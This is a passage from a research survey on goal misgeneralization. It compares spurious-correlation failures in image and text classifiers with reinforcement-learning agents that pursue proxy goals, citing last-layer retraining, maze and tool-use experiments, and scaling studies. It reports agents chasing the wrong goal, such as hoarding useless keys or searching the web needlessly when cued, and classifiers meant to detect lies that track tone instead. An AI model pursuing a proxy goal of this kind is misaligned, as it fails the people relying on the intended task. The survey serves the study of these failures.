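The cue effect is 31% for Model A and zero for Model B. It would be 100% for a classifier that used only the background. A network that often guesses will change many of its answers, but about equally in both directions, so subtracting the second count roughly cancels those changes.

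The testers should also report the cue effect for each kind of bird. If foliage hid the birds, and the model labeled an image "landbird" whenever it could not detect a bird, waterbirds would produce a cue effect but landbirds would not. In Model A, both produce one, with 38 pairs of waterbirds and 24 pairs of landbirds. A careful report would also give each group's accuracy, number of images, and training accuracy, and the rule for choosing the model.

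Somebody might describe Model A as having learned a wrong goal, but Model B has a more ordinary problem. It fails to recognize four waterbirds in ten, wherever they are.

The published numbers for Waterbirds rule out a pure case of Model B. If the background made no difference, a network that scored 60% on waterbirds on land would also score 60% on waterbirds on water, and its average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, could not exceed about 91%. The standard network of Sagawa and colleagues averaged 97.3%. If waterbirds on land were its worst group, it must have recognized about 90% or more of the waterbirds on water, so the background made a difference of at least 30 points. The same arithmetic for CelebA gives a smaller minimum difference, with accuracy of at least roughly 67% for blond women against 41.1% for blond men. Those two groups may also differ in how blond the hair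 is.

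## Does a classifier that fails still have the ability to succeed?

The Waterbirds scores show that the background affected the network's answers, but not whether the network could have recognized the birds without it. The failure fits the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* only if it could, because that definition requires that a little tuning be enough to make the system do the intended task well in the new situation. Researchers can come close to this test for classifiers with a kind of tuning that takes little compute.

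### Refitting the last layer

An image classifier such as ResNet-50 has two parts. A long stack of layers turns the photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features. The final linear layer then computes the weighted totals of these features that decide the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, investigated whether the fault in a failing classifier lies in its features or in the weights. They kept the first part of the network and replaced the second:

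1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the skewed training set.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest, so that the features no longer change.
3. Take images that the network has not trained on and keep equally many from each group. For Waterbirds this gives 133 per group, or 532 in all.
4. Run these images through the frozen network and record their features.
5. Fit a new linear layer to the features by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a label from a weighted sum, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
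6. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

In the balanced images the background does not predict the bird, so a weight on water or trees no longer helps to classify it. The models were a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for the two image tasks and BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, for the two text tasks. The table gives accuracy before and after refitting.

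| Benchmark | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that ordinary training often learns the core features well, but that the final layer gives too much weight to the misleading ones. Across eight combinations of training settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before they refitted the final layer and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterward. A very low score before refitting did not mean that the features were poor.

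*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied the same last-layer refitting on six datasets to compare features from different training methods. On Waterbirds, refitting raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO scored 90.6% before refitting and about 90% after. Once both had a new last layer, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any dataset, and refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks. Group DRO's advantage thus seems to come mainly from better last-layer weights on much the same features.

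Neither paper discusses goal misgeneralization, so applying its capability test to their results is an inference. The test compares tuning with learning the task from scratch, and Kirichenko and colleagues ran nearly that comparison. When they retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. Refitting only the last layer on the same images gave 93.1% and 88.3%. A few hundred images were enough to redirect the trained bird classifier but far too few to train a new one. On this reading, the standard Waterbirds network passes the test easily, and the CelebA network passes by a smaller margin.

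### Does refitting reveal an ability or supply one?

Refitting uses labeled examples, so it could add an ability instead of revealing one the network already had. Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues avoids this problem by leaving the network unchanged and replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain gray. A network trained on the usual 95% correlation scored 73.8% in its worst group on ordinary test images and 93.7% on gray ones. A network trained with every bird on its usual background scored 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on birds against gray scored 95.5%, so on gray images the other two classified birds almost as well as one trained without misleading backgrounds.

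The same researchers also compared the network's scores for a whole picture, for the bird alone and for the background alone. The score for the whole picture was close to the sum of the other two, so the network apparently evaluates bird and background almost separately, adds the results, and makes a mistake when the background contributes more than the bird. This is good evidence that the network had the ability before anyone refitted it.

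If so, the balanced images mainly provide information about which features to use. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) supports this. When Hill and colleagues controlled the group proportions, refitting brought significant gains only if the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Earlier research had suggested that refitting helps even when the two sets are equally skewed. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the benefit came from using images the network had not already fitted closely, but their measurements did not support this explanation. A refitted network also scored about as well as one trained throughout on data with the held-out set's balance, most clearly on CivilComments. Skewed training had left features nearly as useful as those from balanced training, but without balanced examples the new layer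 made the same mistake as the old one.

Refitting can also raise a worst-group score simply by making the network predict a rare label more often. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases showed colored patches stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did, so they added patches to some malignant images for testing. If the network had used a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have missed more of these cancers, but it recognized 65.0% of malignant lesions with a patch and 64.4% without.

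After refitting, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose to 85.8%, while accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Malignant lesions made up only about 12% of the training images, so much of the change may come from a lower threshold for answering "malignant". The added patches may also have affected the network differently from real ones, which makes the comparison less certain.

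A shift in threshold cannot explain the result on Waterbirds. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, refitting raised accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% for landbirds on water. A lower threshold for answering "waterbird" would have helped the first group and hurt the second. Both can improve only if the network distinguishes birds better or relies less on the scene. On CelebA, some of the gain from refitting probably does come from the threshold, since balancing the classes in training is enough to recover much of the lost accuracy.

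### How much comes from ImageNet?

ImageNet contains many photographs of birds, so a network pretrained on it has already learned features that help on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effect of this pretraining from the effect of training on Waterbirds. The next table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark, before refitting | 74.9% | 46.9% |
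| ImageNet, then the benchmark, after refitting | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only, with a new last layer | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Benchmark only, before refitting | 6.9% | 39.8% |
| Benchmark only, after refitting | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the ability came from pretraining on ImageNet. Once both had a new last layer, a network that had never trained on Waterbirds scored only about four points below one that had. Izmailov and colleagues found an even smaller difference with ConvNext Large, a more powerful network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that has separate classes for many of the Waterbirds species. It scored 94.0% without any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They warn against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

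The network trained only on Waterbirds had not learned to recognize birds well enough for the task. Refitting brought its accuracy to 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing between two labels. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, this is a capability failure. The same benchmark can therefore produce either kind of failure, depending on what the network had learned beforehand.

CelebA is different because its training set is more than thirty times as large. A network trained only on CelebA reached 85.0% after refitting, well above the 73.1% for ImageNet features alone. Most of the hair-color information in its features must have come from the same skewed training that produced the low score.

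The definition does not require an ability to come from a particular source, so a pretrained bird classifier can qualify. But "from scratch" is ambiguous for such a network, because it could mean starting from random weights or from pretrained ones. The failing bird classifier looks much more capable than a network with random weights, but only slightly more capable than a pretrained network that has not been trained on the task. Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that a classifier can have an ability and not use it, but weak evidence that skewed training can teach the ability and the wrong habit together. CelebA is better evidence for the second claim.

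### When the cue never fails

In CoinRun the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so the closest parallel is a classifier whose cue matches the label in every training image. Kirichenko and colleagues tested such classifiers, which had not been pretrained, on pictures they call Dominoes. The top half of each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the cue. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. Depending on the version, it shows one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. With a perfect cue, networks scored 0% in the worst group on all three versions. Refitting gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks.

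High accuracy after refitting doesn't prove that the network had learned about clothes, because features learned from one kind of picture may also be useful for another. The researchers therefore trained a control network on the top halves alone, then refitted its last layer to classify the bottom halves. It reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. With a perfect cue, the networks trained on whole pictures clearly beat the control only on digits, where they reached 99%. Their results on the other two versions were comparable to the control's, so refitting may have supplied whatever ability they showed there.

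This changed when the cue was right in only 99% or 95% of training pictures. The refitted networks then beat the control on all three versions and came close to the accuracy of networks trained without the cue. The evidence that a classifier keeps its ability is therefore stronger when the cue sometimes fails in training than when it never does. This complicates the comparison with CoinRun, because only a perfect cue makes the proxy and the intended goal equally good in training.

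Networks also learn the core feature more slowly when the cue is strong. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters*, using artificial data in which every input is a string of +1s and −1s. They varied how complex the cue was and how often it agreed with the label. In one setting, the label is the product of ten particular entries, and the cue is the product of four others. Such products are among the hardest patterns for a network to learn, and longer ones are harder than shorter ones.

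The simpler the cue, the longer the network took to learn the core feature. The strength of the correlation had little effect on this time up to a threshold, above which the time rose sharply. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network still learned the core feature perfectly, even when the cue was right 99% of the time. With a limited training set, slower learning meant lower accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a similar order in images, where the cue's contribution to the network's output settled much sooner than the core feature's.

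The five-color version of Colored MNIST has the same pattern with a small network that had no pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Share of training images with the usual color | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Without any link between color and class, ordinary training reached 94.5%. So as the correlation rose to 95%, the network's features for shape stayed almost as good as they could be, although its answers depended more and more on color. Above 95%, the features were worse, or at least less useful to a linear layer.

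### What a new last layer cannot undo

How well refitting works depends on whether the network represents the cue and the core feature separately. In the artificial data, Qiu and colleagues found that some neurons specialized in the cue and others in the core feature, so refitting could reduce the weights on the cue neurons. Le and colleagues found both kinds of neuron in the skin classifier too, along with neurons that responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present. A linear layer can only scale such a neuron's whole output, so it cannot separate the two responses. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) attributes some of this mixing to a standard step just before the last layer, which averages each feature over the whole image and so discards its location. In its experiments, refitting reduced the cue's influence but did not remove it.

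Useful information can also disappear before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted the new classifier to features from every layer and got significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A poor result from refitting the last layer is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks an ability, because the ability may depend on information in earlier layers.

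Refitting leaves a larger shortfall on harder tasks. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces SpuCoSun, an image dataset with four classes and 16 groups. Refitting one layer raised worst-group accuracy from 29.3% to 67.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 79.9%. Training on balanced groups reached only 69.9% in the worst group, so refitting only one layer is not the main cause of the shortfall here.

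Kirichenko and colleagues found a clearer limit to refitting the last layer, using pictures whose texture suggests one class and shape another. An ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Changing which feature a network relies on can therefore require retraining more than the last layer.

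Researchers still rely on the method and its premise. Luo and colleagues finish their 2026 procedure by refitting the last layer on generated images instead of a balanced set collected by hand.

### Errors in a predictable direction

Consistent errors can also show that a failing system is competent at something. The original Colored MNIST has two labels, so a network that had simply broken, and either guessed or gave the same answer every time, would score about 50% on the test. Such a network would resemble the agent that got stuck when experimenters flipped its view of the world. The ordinarily trained network scored 17.1%, which is so far below chance that its errors must have been consistent.

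Color provides one, because its link with the label is reversed in the test, and following it every time would give only 10%. Suppose that the network follows color in a share q of the images and guesses in the rest. Then:

Accuracy = 0.10 × q + 0.50 × (1 − q)

A score of 17.1% gives a q of about 82%. If the network instead reads the digit correctly whenever it does not follow color, the 0.50 becomes 0.75, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. That raises q to about 89%. Real networks do not divide images this neatly, but under either assumption the network follows color on most images.

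The training score of 87.4% fits this explanation. Color matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images, and no rule based on color and shape could be expected to do better on new images of the same kind. The network probably gained the extra 2.4 points by memorizing some training images, which would not help it on the test.

A score this far below chance is good evidence that the behavior is consistent with some other goal, which is one part of the definition of goal misgeneralization, but it is not evidence for the part about capability. With slightly different values of q, the calculation gives 17.1% both for a network that can read digits and for one that can only guess at them. The network is clearly competent at detecting color, but the designers wanted it to read digits.

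Swapping the network's two output labels would raise its test accuracy from 17.1% to 82.9%, above the 75% that a perfect reader of digits would get. This takes almost no tuning, but it would make the network no better at reading digits. A test of capability therefore has to use images in which color does not help predict the label in either direction, as the balanced sets for refitting do.

The network trained on the five-color version passes both parts better than any other benchmark network discussed so far. With a correlation of 99.5%, it answered almost entirely by color, and refitting then brought worst-group accuracy to 80.4%. However, the balanced images came from a tenth of MNIST, or several thousand digits, and a new network could probably learn to read digits quite well from that many. Even if refitting was quick, it compares much less favorably with learning from scratch here than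 on Waterbirds.

Scores below 50% in a single group, such as the 46.9% on CelebA, are harder to interpret because they can also result from a general tendency to underpredict a rare label. The original Colored MNIST avoids this problem because its labels are about equally common and the score covers both labels.

### Results that would change the argument

A wider version of the Dominoes control could most seriously challenge the view that these failures are small cases of goal misgeneralization. Researchers could train networks from random starting weights on many datasets with a perfect cue, then refit each one and compare it with a refitted network that had seen only the cue. If the two usually did equally well, the ability would be coming from the refitting, and the classifiers most like the CoinRun agent would turn out to have failed because they lacked the ability to succeed. If the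 first network usually did better, the view would have stronger support than it does now.

People who think worst-group failure and wrong-goal pursuit are different phenomena can accept the refitting results and still deny that a classifier has a goal. A more direct test of their view would be to refit only the layer of the coin agent that chooses moves, using a few levels with the coin in random places, while freezing the rest of its network. If the agent then went for the coin, it and the bird classifier would have failed in the same way, by giving too little weight to a feature they had already learned. That would make it harder to treat the two failures as different in kind.

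If the agent still ignored the coin, its features might not represent coins well enough. This is plausible because the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates of future reward. The agent, which is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, might then fail a capability test that the bird classifier passes.

A test on networks whose faults are known in advance could persuade those who consider the score alone inconclusive to give refitting more weight. One set of networks would rely on the background, and the other would recognize waterbirds poorly on any background. If refitting greatly improved only the first set, a large gain would be good evidence that a network had an ability it wasn't using. If refitting improved both sets equally, the gain would be as ambiguous as the original score.

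## Which proxy is learned, and does greater competence help?

If the bird classifier and the coin agent fail for the same reason, whatever makes a background easier to learn than a bird should also make the end of a level easier to learn than a coin. Few experiments compare classifiers and agents directly, so most of the evidence comes from separate studies of each.

### Why simple features tend to win

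When several rules fit the training data, neural networks tend to learn a simple one. This is called simplicity bias, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains it by comparing training with data compression. In this comparison, a sender has to pass on the labels of some images to a receiver who already has the images. The sender can transmit a rule for predicting the labels, plus a correction wherever the rule is wrong. A simple rule takes little space but may need many corrections, and the best rule is the one that makes the whole message, including corrections, shortest.

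Suppose, as an invented example, that a background rule is right for 95% of the images, so correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per image. A rule for recognizing birds needs no corrections but takes 10,000 more bits to write down. The bird rule then gives a shorter total description only if there are more than about 35,000 images. Marty and colleagues predict this kind of switch from shortcuts to complex features as the amount of data grows, and on a partly synthetic benchmark, real networks went through the same sequence of features as ideal compression. The account also implies that no amount of data favors replacing a simple cue that is always right, which was the coin agent's situation.

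How often a cue is right matters together with how prominent it is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a condition for a simple linear model. Let β_c be the strength of the core feature, meaning the size of the number that represents it in the input, and β_s the strength of the cue. Let α be the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. The cue wins if:

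β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

Each side of the condition is the average agreement between a feature and the label, which determines how much the first step of training changes that feature's weight. To meet the condition, a cue that is right 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds, has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, while one that is right 75% of the time has to be twice as strong. In simulations, the model's behavior changed where the condition predicted.

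Simplicity bias does not always favor the proxy. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes networks trained on handwritten digits with an added pixel as the misleading cue. When the pixel was faint, the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, did better than a newer one called Muon. The researchers think stochastic gradient descent's bias toward the dominant feature helped because the digit was dominant. With a brighter pixel, Muon did better because it learned both features at the same time. So the same data can lead to more or less reliance on a proxy depending on the training algorithm.

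Langosco and colleagues similarly expected agents to learn proxies made of simpler features or features that suit the network. They added a reason specific to reinforcement learning, that a proxy may provide feedback more often than the intended goal does.

Agents can also learn to treat a step toward a reward as a goal in itself. In another game, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Classifying a photograph of a bird involves no such steps, so the worst-group benchmarks have no close counterpart to this source of wrong goals.

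### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow color or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the only path to the gem went through the line. The result looks like a simplicity bias toward color over shape.

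*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a different explanation. One complication was that the game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it. This made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, so the original agent may sometimes have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

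They therefore built a simpler maze with pure colors and no dead ends, where training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and ran them for over 10 million episodes. A typical trained agent reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for random moves, so agents differed mostly in where they went rather than how well they moved.

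The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, although several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line. A general preference for color over shape cannot explain this, because the gem was still yellow and the line was not.

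The explanation is that a computer stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red numbers, the green numbers or both. An agent that uses only the green numbers can't tell a green line from the yellow line it saw in training. An agent that uses only the red numbers can see the yellow gem but not the green line.

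Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background pictures had made some channels more useful than others, so they repeated the experiment with plain black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers of these agents preferred each. An agent's choice between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

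There were also rare exceptions. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and navigated well. Testing only a few agents would probably have missed it.

The maze agents resembled classifiers in relying on whatever part of the input was enough for the task, and people's categories of color and shape did not describe that part well. The seed also matters for both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite research in which retraining a model with a new seed left its ordinary test score unchanged but altered its results on unfamiliar data. This similarity is only weak evidence that the two failures are the same, because any learner might vary in this way when its training data leave the right answer open. The researchers also acknowledge that the mazes may have been too simple to give the agents a reason to learn what a line is.

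In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) had similar difficulty predicting which goal an agent would choose. Agents in their simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and it was often impossible to explain which one an agent chose. An ordinarily trained Waterbirds network uses both the bird and the background, so it is more like an agent than the coin example suggests.

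### Can one score predict the winner?

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports a larger set of maze experiments with the opposite result for color and shape. Agents trained to reach an object with one of four shapes and one of three colors then had to choose between two objects. Shape generally affected their choice more than color did. An X shape had the most influence and the color black the least.

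The choices were also consistent enough to summarize with one score per object, like the ratings of chess players. In this model, the probability that an agent chooses object A over object B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices correctly predicted its more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs of objects. The agents had trained with only one object in the maze at a time, so training never required them to rank objects. These experiments used one type of network and one seed for each agent, and the researchers attribute the importance of shape to that type of network.

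Some of the agents were trained a second time with a new goal object. If the new object shared a feature with the old one, the agents came to value the shared feature more and learned much less about the new feature than they otherwise would have. The researchers compare this with gradient starvation, in which a feature that a network has already learned makes it learn others more slowly. A network that learns the background first and the bird more slowly may be showing the same effect. This similarity is better evidence of a common cause than agreement about color and shape would be, but nobody has tested whether the mechanism is the same.

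In August 2026, researchers applied a similar scoring method to classifiers built from a language model. They defined 37 text features, such as being in Spanish, containing code or making false claims. For each contest between two features, they trained the model on passages in which the features always went together, for example Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The classifier sorted these passages by language, even if the trainer had wanted it to detect code.

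The features made 663 usable pairs. Each pair had two versions, since one can also train on English code and Spanish prose, which gave 1,326 contests on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers gave each feature a single number, its strength, and found that:

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The margin is in log-odds, so a difference of 3 means the classifier favors A's answer by about 20 to 1. When the researchers left a pair out and estimated the strengths from all the others, the feature with the higher estimated strength won in 92.4% of the fine-tuned pairs.

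Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, flattery and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This ranking is a problem for anyone training a lie detector. If the lies in the training data have a flat tone and the true statements an emotional one, the detector will probably learn to detect tone instead. In one such test, the classifier still relied on tone when the researchers made every sentence of a passage false.

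When the prompt named the property to classify by, fine-tuning usually moved the classifier toward that property, including in most cases where it would otherwise have favored a competing one. The instruction made little difference to probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activity while the model stays fixed. A trainer has no comparable way to specify the intended property to an image classifier like the one for birds.

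The part of the study most relevant to agents used an earlier list of 21 features. The researchers trained the model to behave differently on the two classes of text, for instance cheerful on one and gloomy on the other, or truthful and deceptive. If two features differed clearly in strength, the one the model relied on for labeling also determined how it behaved. Reward models followed the same ranking. So at least within one language model, the same bias can determine which cue is used for both labels and behavior. However, the behavior was a written reply, not a long series of actions, and the researchers list reinforcement learning as future work.

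No single ranking of features holds everywhere, even for classifiers. Feature strengths for fine-tuning and for probes had a rank correlation of only 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order. In some pairs, reversing which values of the two features went together changed which feature the classifier relied on. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuned classifiers gave the same answer to almost every passage, and retraining on the same data sometimes produced a classifier that relied on the other feature. Since two classifiers based on the same model can disagree about as much as a bird classifier and a maze agent that rank color and shape differently, such a difference is weak evidence that the classifier and the agent fail for different reasons.

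The researchers have doubts about the study's rigor. People designed the experiments, but an AI system carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. Their main worry is the process that generated the passages, which they checked only by reading samples.

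### Will more capable models make the failure fade?

Some writers on AI safety forums expect failures of ability to fade as models grow and failures of goal to get worse. They argue that almost everything in training rewards general ability, but training does not correct a proxy that gets as much reward as the intended goal. A more skillful coin agent would reach the right-hand end more often. If they are right, comparing smaller and larger models is another way to test what the benchmarks measure. A low worst-group score should improve with more capable models if it came from poor ability, but not if it came from something like a wrong goal.

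Such a test needs to distinguish the two failures as models change. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether models will fail by pursuing unintended goals or by doing things that serve no goal. They divide a model's error into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes when the model repeats the task. A model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance.

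High incoherence is a good reason to doubt that a model is pursuing a wrong goal, but low incoherence is less informative, at least for classifiers. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so all of its error counts as bias, whether it relies on the background or cannot recognize the bird.

### A cue for the wrong tool

The tool-use experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that competence can make an agent more vulnerable to a misleading cue. Besides the web-index tag, they tested several other cues, including a tag reading "reference" and an instruction about how to format the final answer. In training, all three appeared only with the factual questions. The table shows how much more often the trained agents searched the web for a mathematics problem when the cue was present. The hard problems, unlike the school-level ones, are of the kind used in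 training.

| Cue added to factual questions in training | Hard problems | School-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | +19.9 points | +39.2 points |
| "Reference" tag | +7.7 points | +20.1 points |
| Answer-format instruction | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| Three cues that resemble computer code | +3.5 points at most | +0.5 points at most |

The format instruction also seems to have lowered the agent's accuracy. On the school-level problems, the agent scored 81.6% with the instruction and 93.4% without it.

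Yang and colleagues then reversed the design. They put the code-like cues in the mathematics problems, for which the agent could run Python, and tested the agent on factual questions. It used Python hardly more than agents trained without the cues, although the cues had been just as reliable in training. The misleading cues had a clear effect only for the tool the agent had learned to use well, and they argue that this difference in learning explains the result. Over 30 training steps, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics.

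Another possible explanation was that code-like cues are weaker. When the researchers put search-like cues in the mathematics problems, the agent still did not learn to use Python needlessly, which supports their account. But the meaning of the cue matters too, since code-like cues had little effect even when they accompanied the task that the agent did learn (last row of the table).

The link with competence should be read more narrowly than it is in the general forecast. The language model already solved about 90% of the school-level problems before this training, so it was fairly competent at mathematics. The difference was in how much it improved during the experiment. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to come before success, so a cue may become tied to a tool only while training is making the agent use that tool more successfully. A model that had reached the same ability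 earlier, on data without the cue, might not be vulnerable.

This could also explain why the tool-using agent differed from classifiers. A network trained on Waterbirds for only one epoch relied almost entirely on the background, well before it could recognize the rare birds. Its training labels showed which answer goes with water from the first image, whereas the agent first had to discover which tool brought reward.

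In other respects the agent behaved like a classifier. Yang and colleagues varied how often the format instruction accompanied questions suited to a search. Needless searches on hard problems rose by 21.7 points when it always did, 12.1 points at 90% and 11.7 points at 80%, but did not rise at 70%. The condition for linear models also predicts such a threshold. Game-playing agents can keep an imperfect proxy too. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese placed somewhere within the upper right part of a maze, and it kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

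All the tool-use results come from experiments with one 7-billion-parameter model, two tools and artificial cues, and each version of the experiment had a single training run. Changing the seed alone altered what a maze agent pursued, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but an increase of 39.2 points is hard to dismiss as noise.

### Larger models on CelebA and UrbanCars

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, examined one form of competence, model size. They tested 194 publicly available models that match images with descriptions, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They used the CelebA hair-color task and UrbanCars, whose images show a city car or a country car with two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. The eight groups in UrbanCars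 cover every combination of car, background and object.

| Measure | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model of the same design | +2.63 points | −0.56 points | −4.22 points |

The last row is the most informative about size, because it compares models with the same training data, image resolution and general design. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars it was better in 12 and worse in 13, with large gains and losses. In one pair, ImageNet accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.0% while worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell from 76.8% to 31.2%. Greater size therefore brought no dependable improvement on UrbanCars, though the average decline of 4.22 points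 does not show that larger models are generally worse on it.

Sarridis and colleagues also examined when larger models performed better. The correlation between model size and performance was 0.52 when the background and the object both fitted the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. They suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps when the context is right. The correlation between the amount of training data and performance was almost the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. This agrees with the compression-based prediction that more data lead networks toward complex features, although the web images in these training sets are far from the conditions that theory assumes.

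Data quality also seemed to matter. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% accuracy in the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. That comparison mixes different model designs, so filtering may not account for the whole gap. Competence gained from more or better data may thus reduce reliance on a proxy, even if competence gained from a larger network does not.

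These results only partly support the forum writers, who expected failures of goal to get worse with scale. The UrbanCars failures mostly persisted without a clear trend. A lack of ability could also explain this, if larger networks are no better at recognizing cars in unusual places. Worst-group accuracy has the same weakness here as on CelebA, since a model that answers "country" too readily will do badly on some city cars whatever the background. The models had no training on the task and chose between short descriptions, so the wording affects the scores. With different descriptions, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.19 instead of 0.05.

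The models are also small by the standards of 2026, and none of them acted as an agent. The text-feature experiments' one result for a larger model is more encouraging. In a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, all the safety-relevant features were stronger under fine-tuning than in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, harmful advice most of all, and naming the intended feature worked even for lying. The larger model also belongs to a later generation, so size may not be the only reason.

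## Do remedies for classifiers also correct agents?

If the same remedy corrects both a bird classifier and a coin agent, that is some evidence that their failures have a common cause, though not proof, because one remedy can correct failures with different causes. Researchers have rarely tried one method on both kinds of system, but they have developed closely related methods for each.

### Training for the worst case

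If L(g) is a classifier's average loss on the training examples in group g, group DRO minimizes:

max over all groups g of L(g)

To do this efficiently, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q(g), with the weights adding up to 1, and repeat three steps:

1. Draw a training example from some group g and calculate the loss on it.
2. Multiply q(g) by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
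3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, with a step proportional to q(g).

Suppose the loss is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for each of the other three groups, η is 0.01, and each group starts with 25% of the weight. If the losses stay the same, waterbirds on land have 69% of the weight after 100 draws from each group. The model therefore learns mostly from the group with the highest loss until that loss falls.

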